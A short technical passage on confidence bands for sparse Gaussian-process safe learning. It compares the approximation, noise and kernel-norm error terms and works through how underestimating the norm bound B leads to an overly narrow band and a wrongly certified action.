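The approximation term exceeds the norm term once s reaches about 1, whatever the value of B. With B = 2, it exceeds the noise term once s reaches about 6. If s stays well below 1, the approximation term is therefore never the largest term in the band.

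The terms also differ in how well a user can check them. The learner can calculate s from its own inputs and reduce it by adding inducing points. An engineer can estimate R from repeated readings at a known safe action, though the sample may miss rare large errors. The norm bound B remains an assumption. So if the user measures s, the norm bound and the kernel are weaker links than the approximation. But if the user runs a sparse GP with β = 2 and never checks s, the approximation can be the worst error, as it was for the displaced inducing point.

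Underestimating B narrows the confidence band more in a sparse model than in an exact one. Suppose the engineer assumes B = 2 but the true norm is 8. For an exact GP with the same standard deviation of 0.1, the band would be too narrow by up to 0.6 kN. With a sparse GP and s = 1, the shortfall doubles to 1.2 kN because the approximation term uses the same wrong B. The learner would calculate a half-width of 0.95 kN and certify the action, but with the correct norm the theorem requires 2.15 kN.
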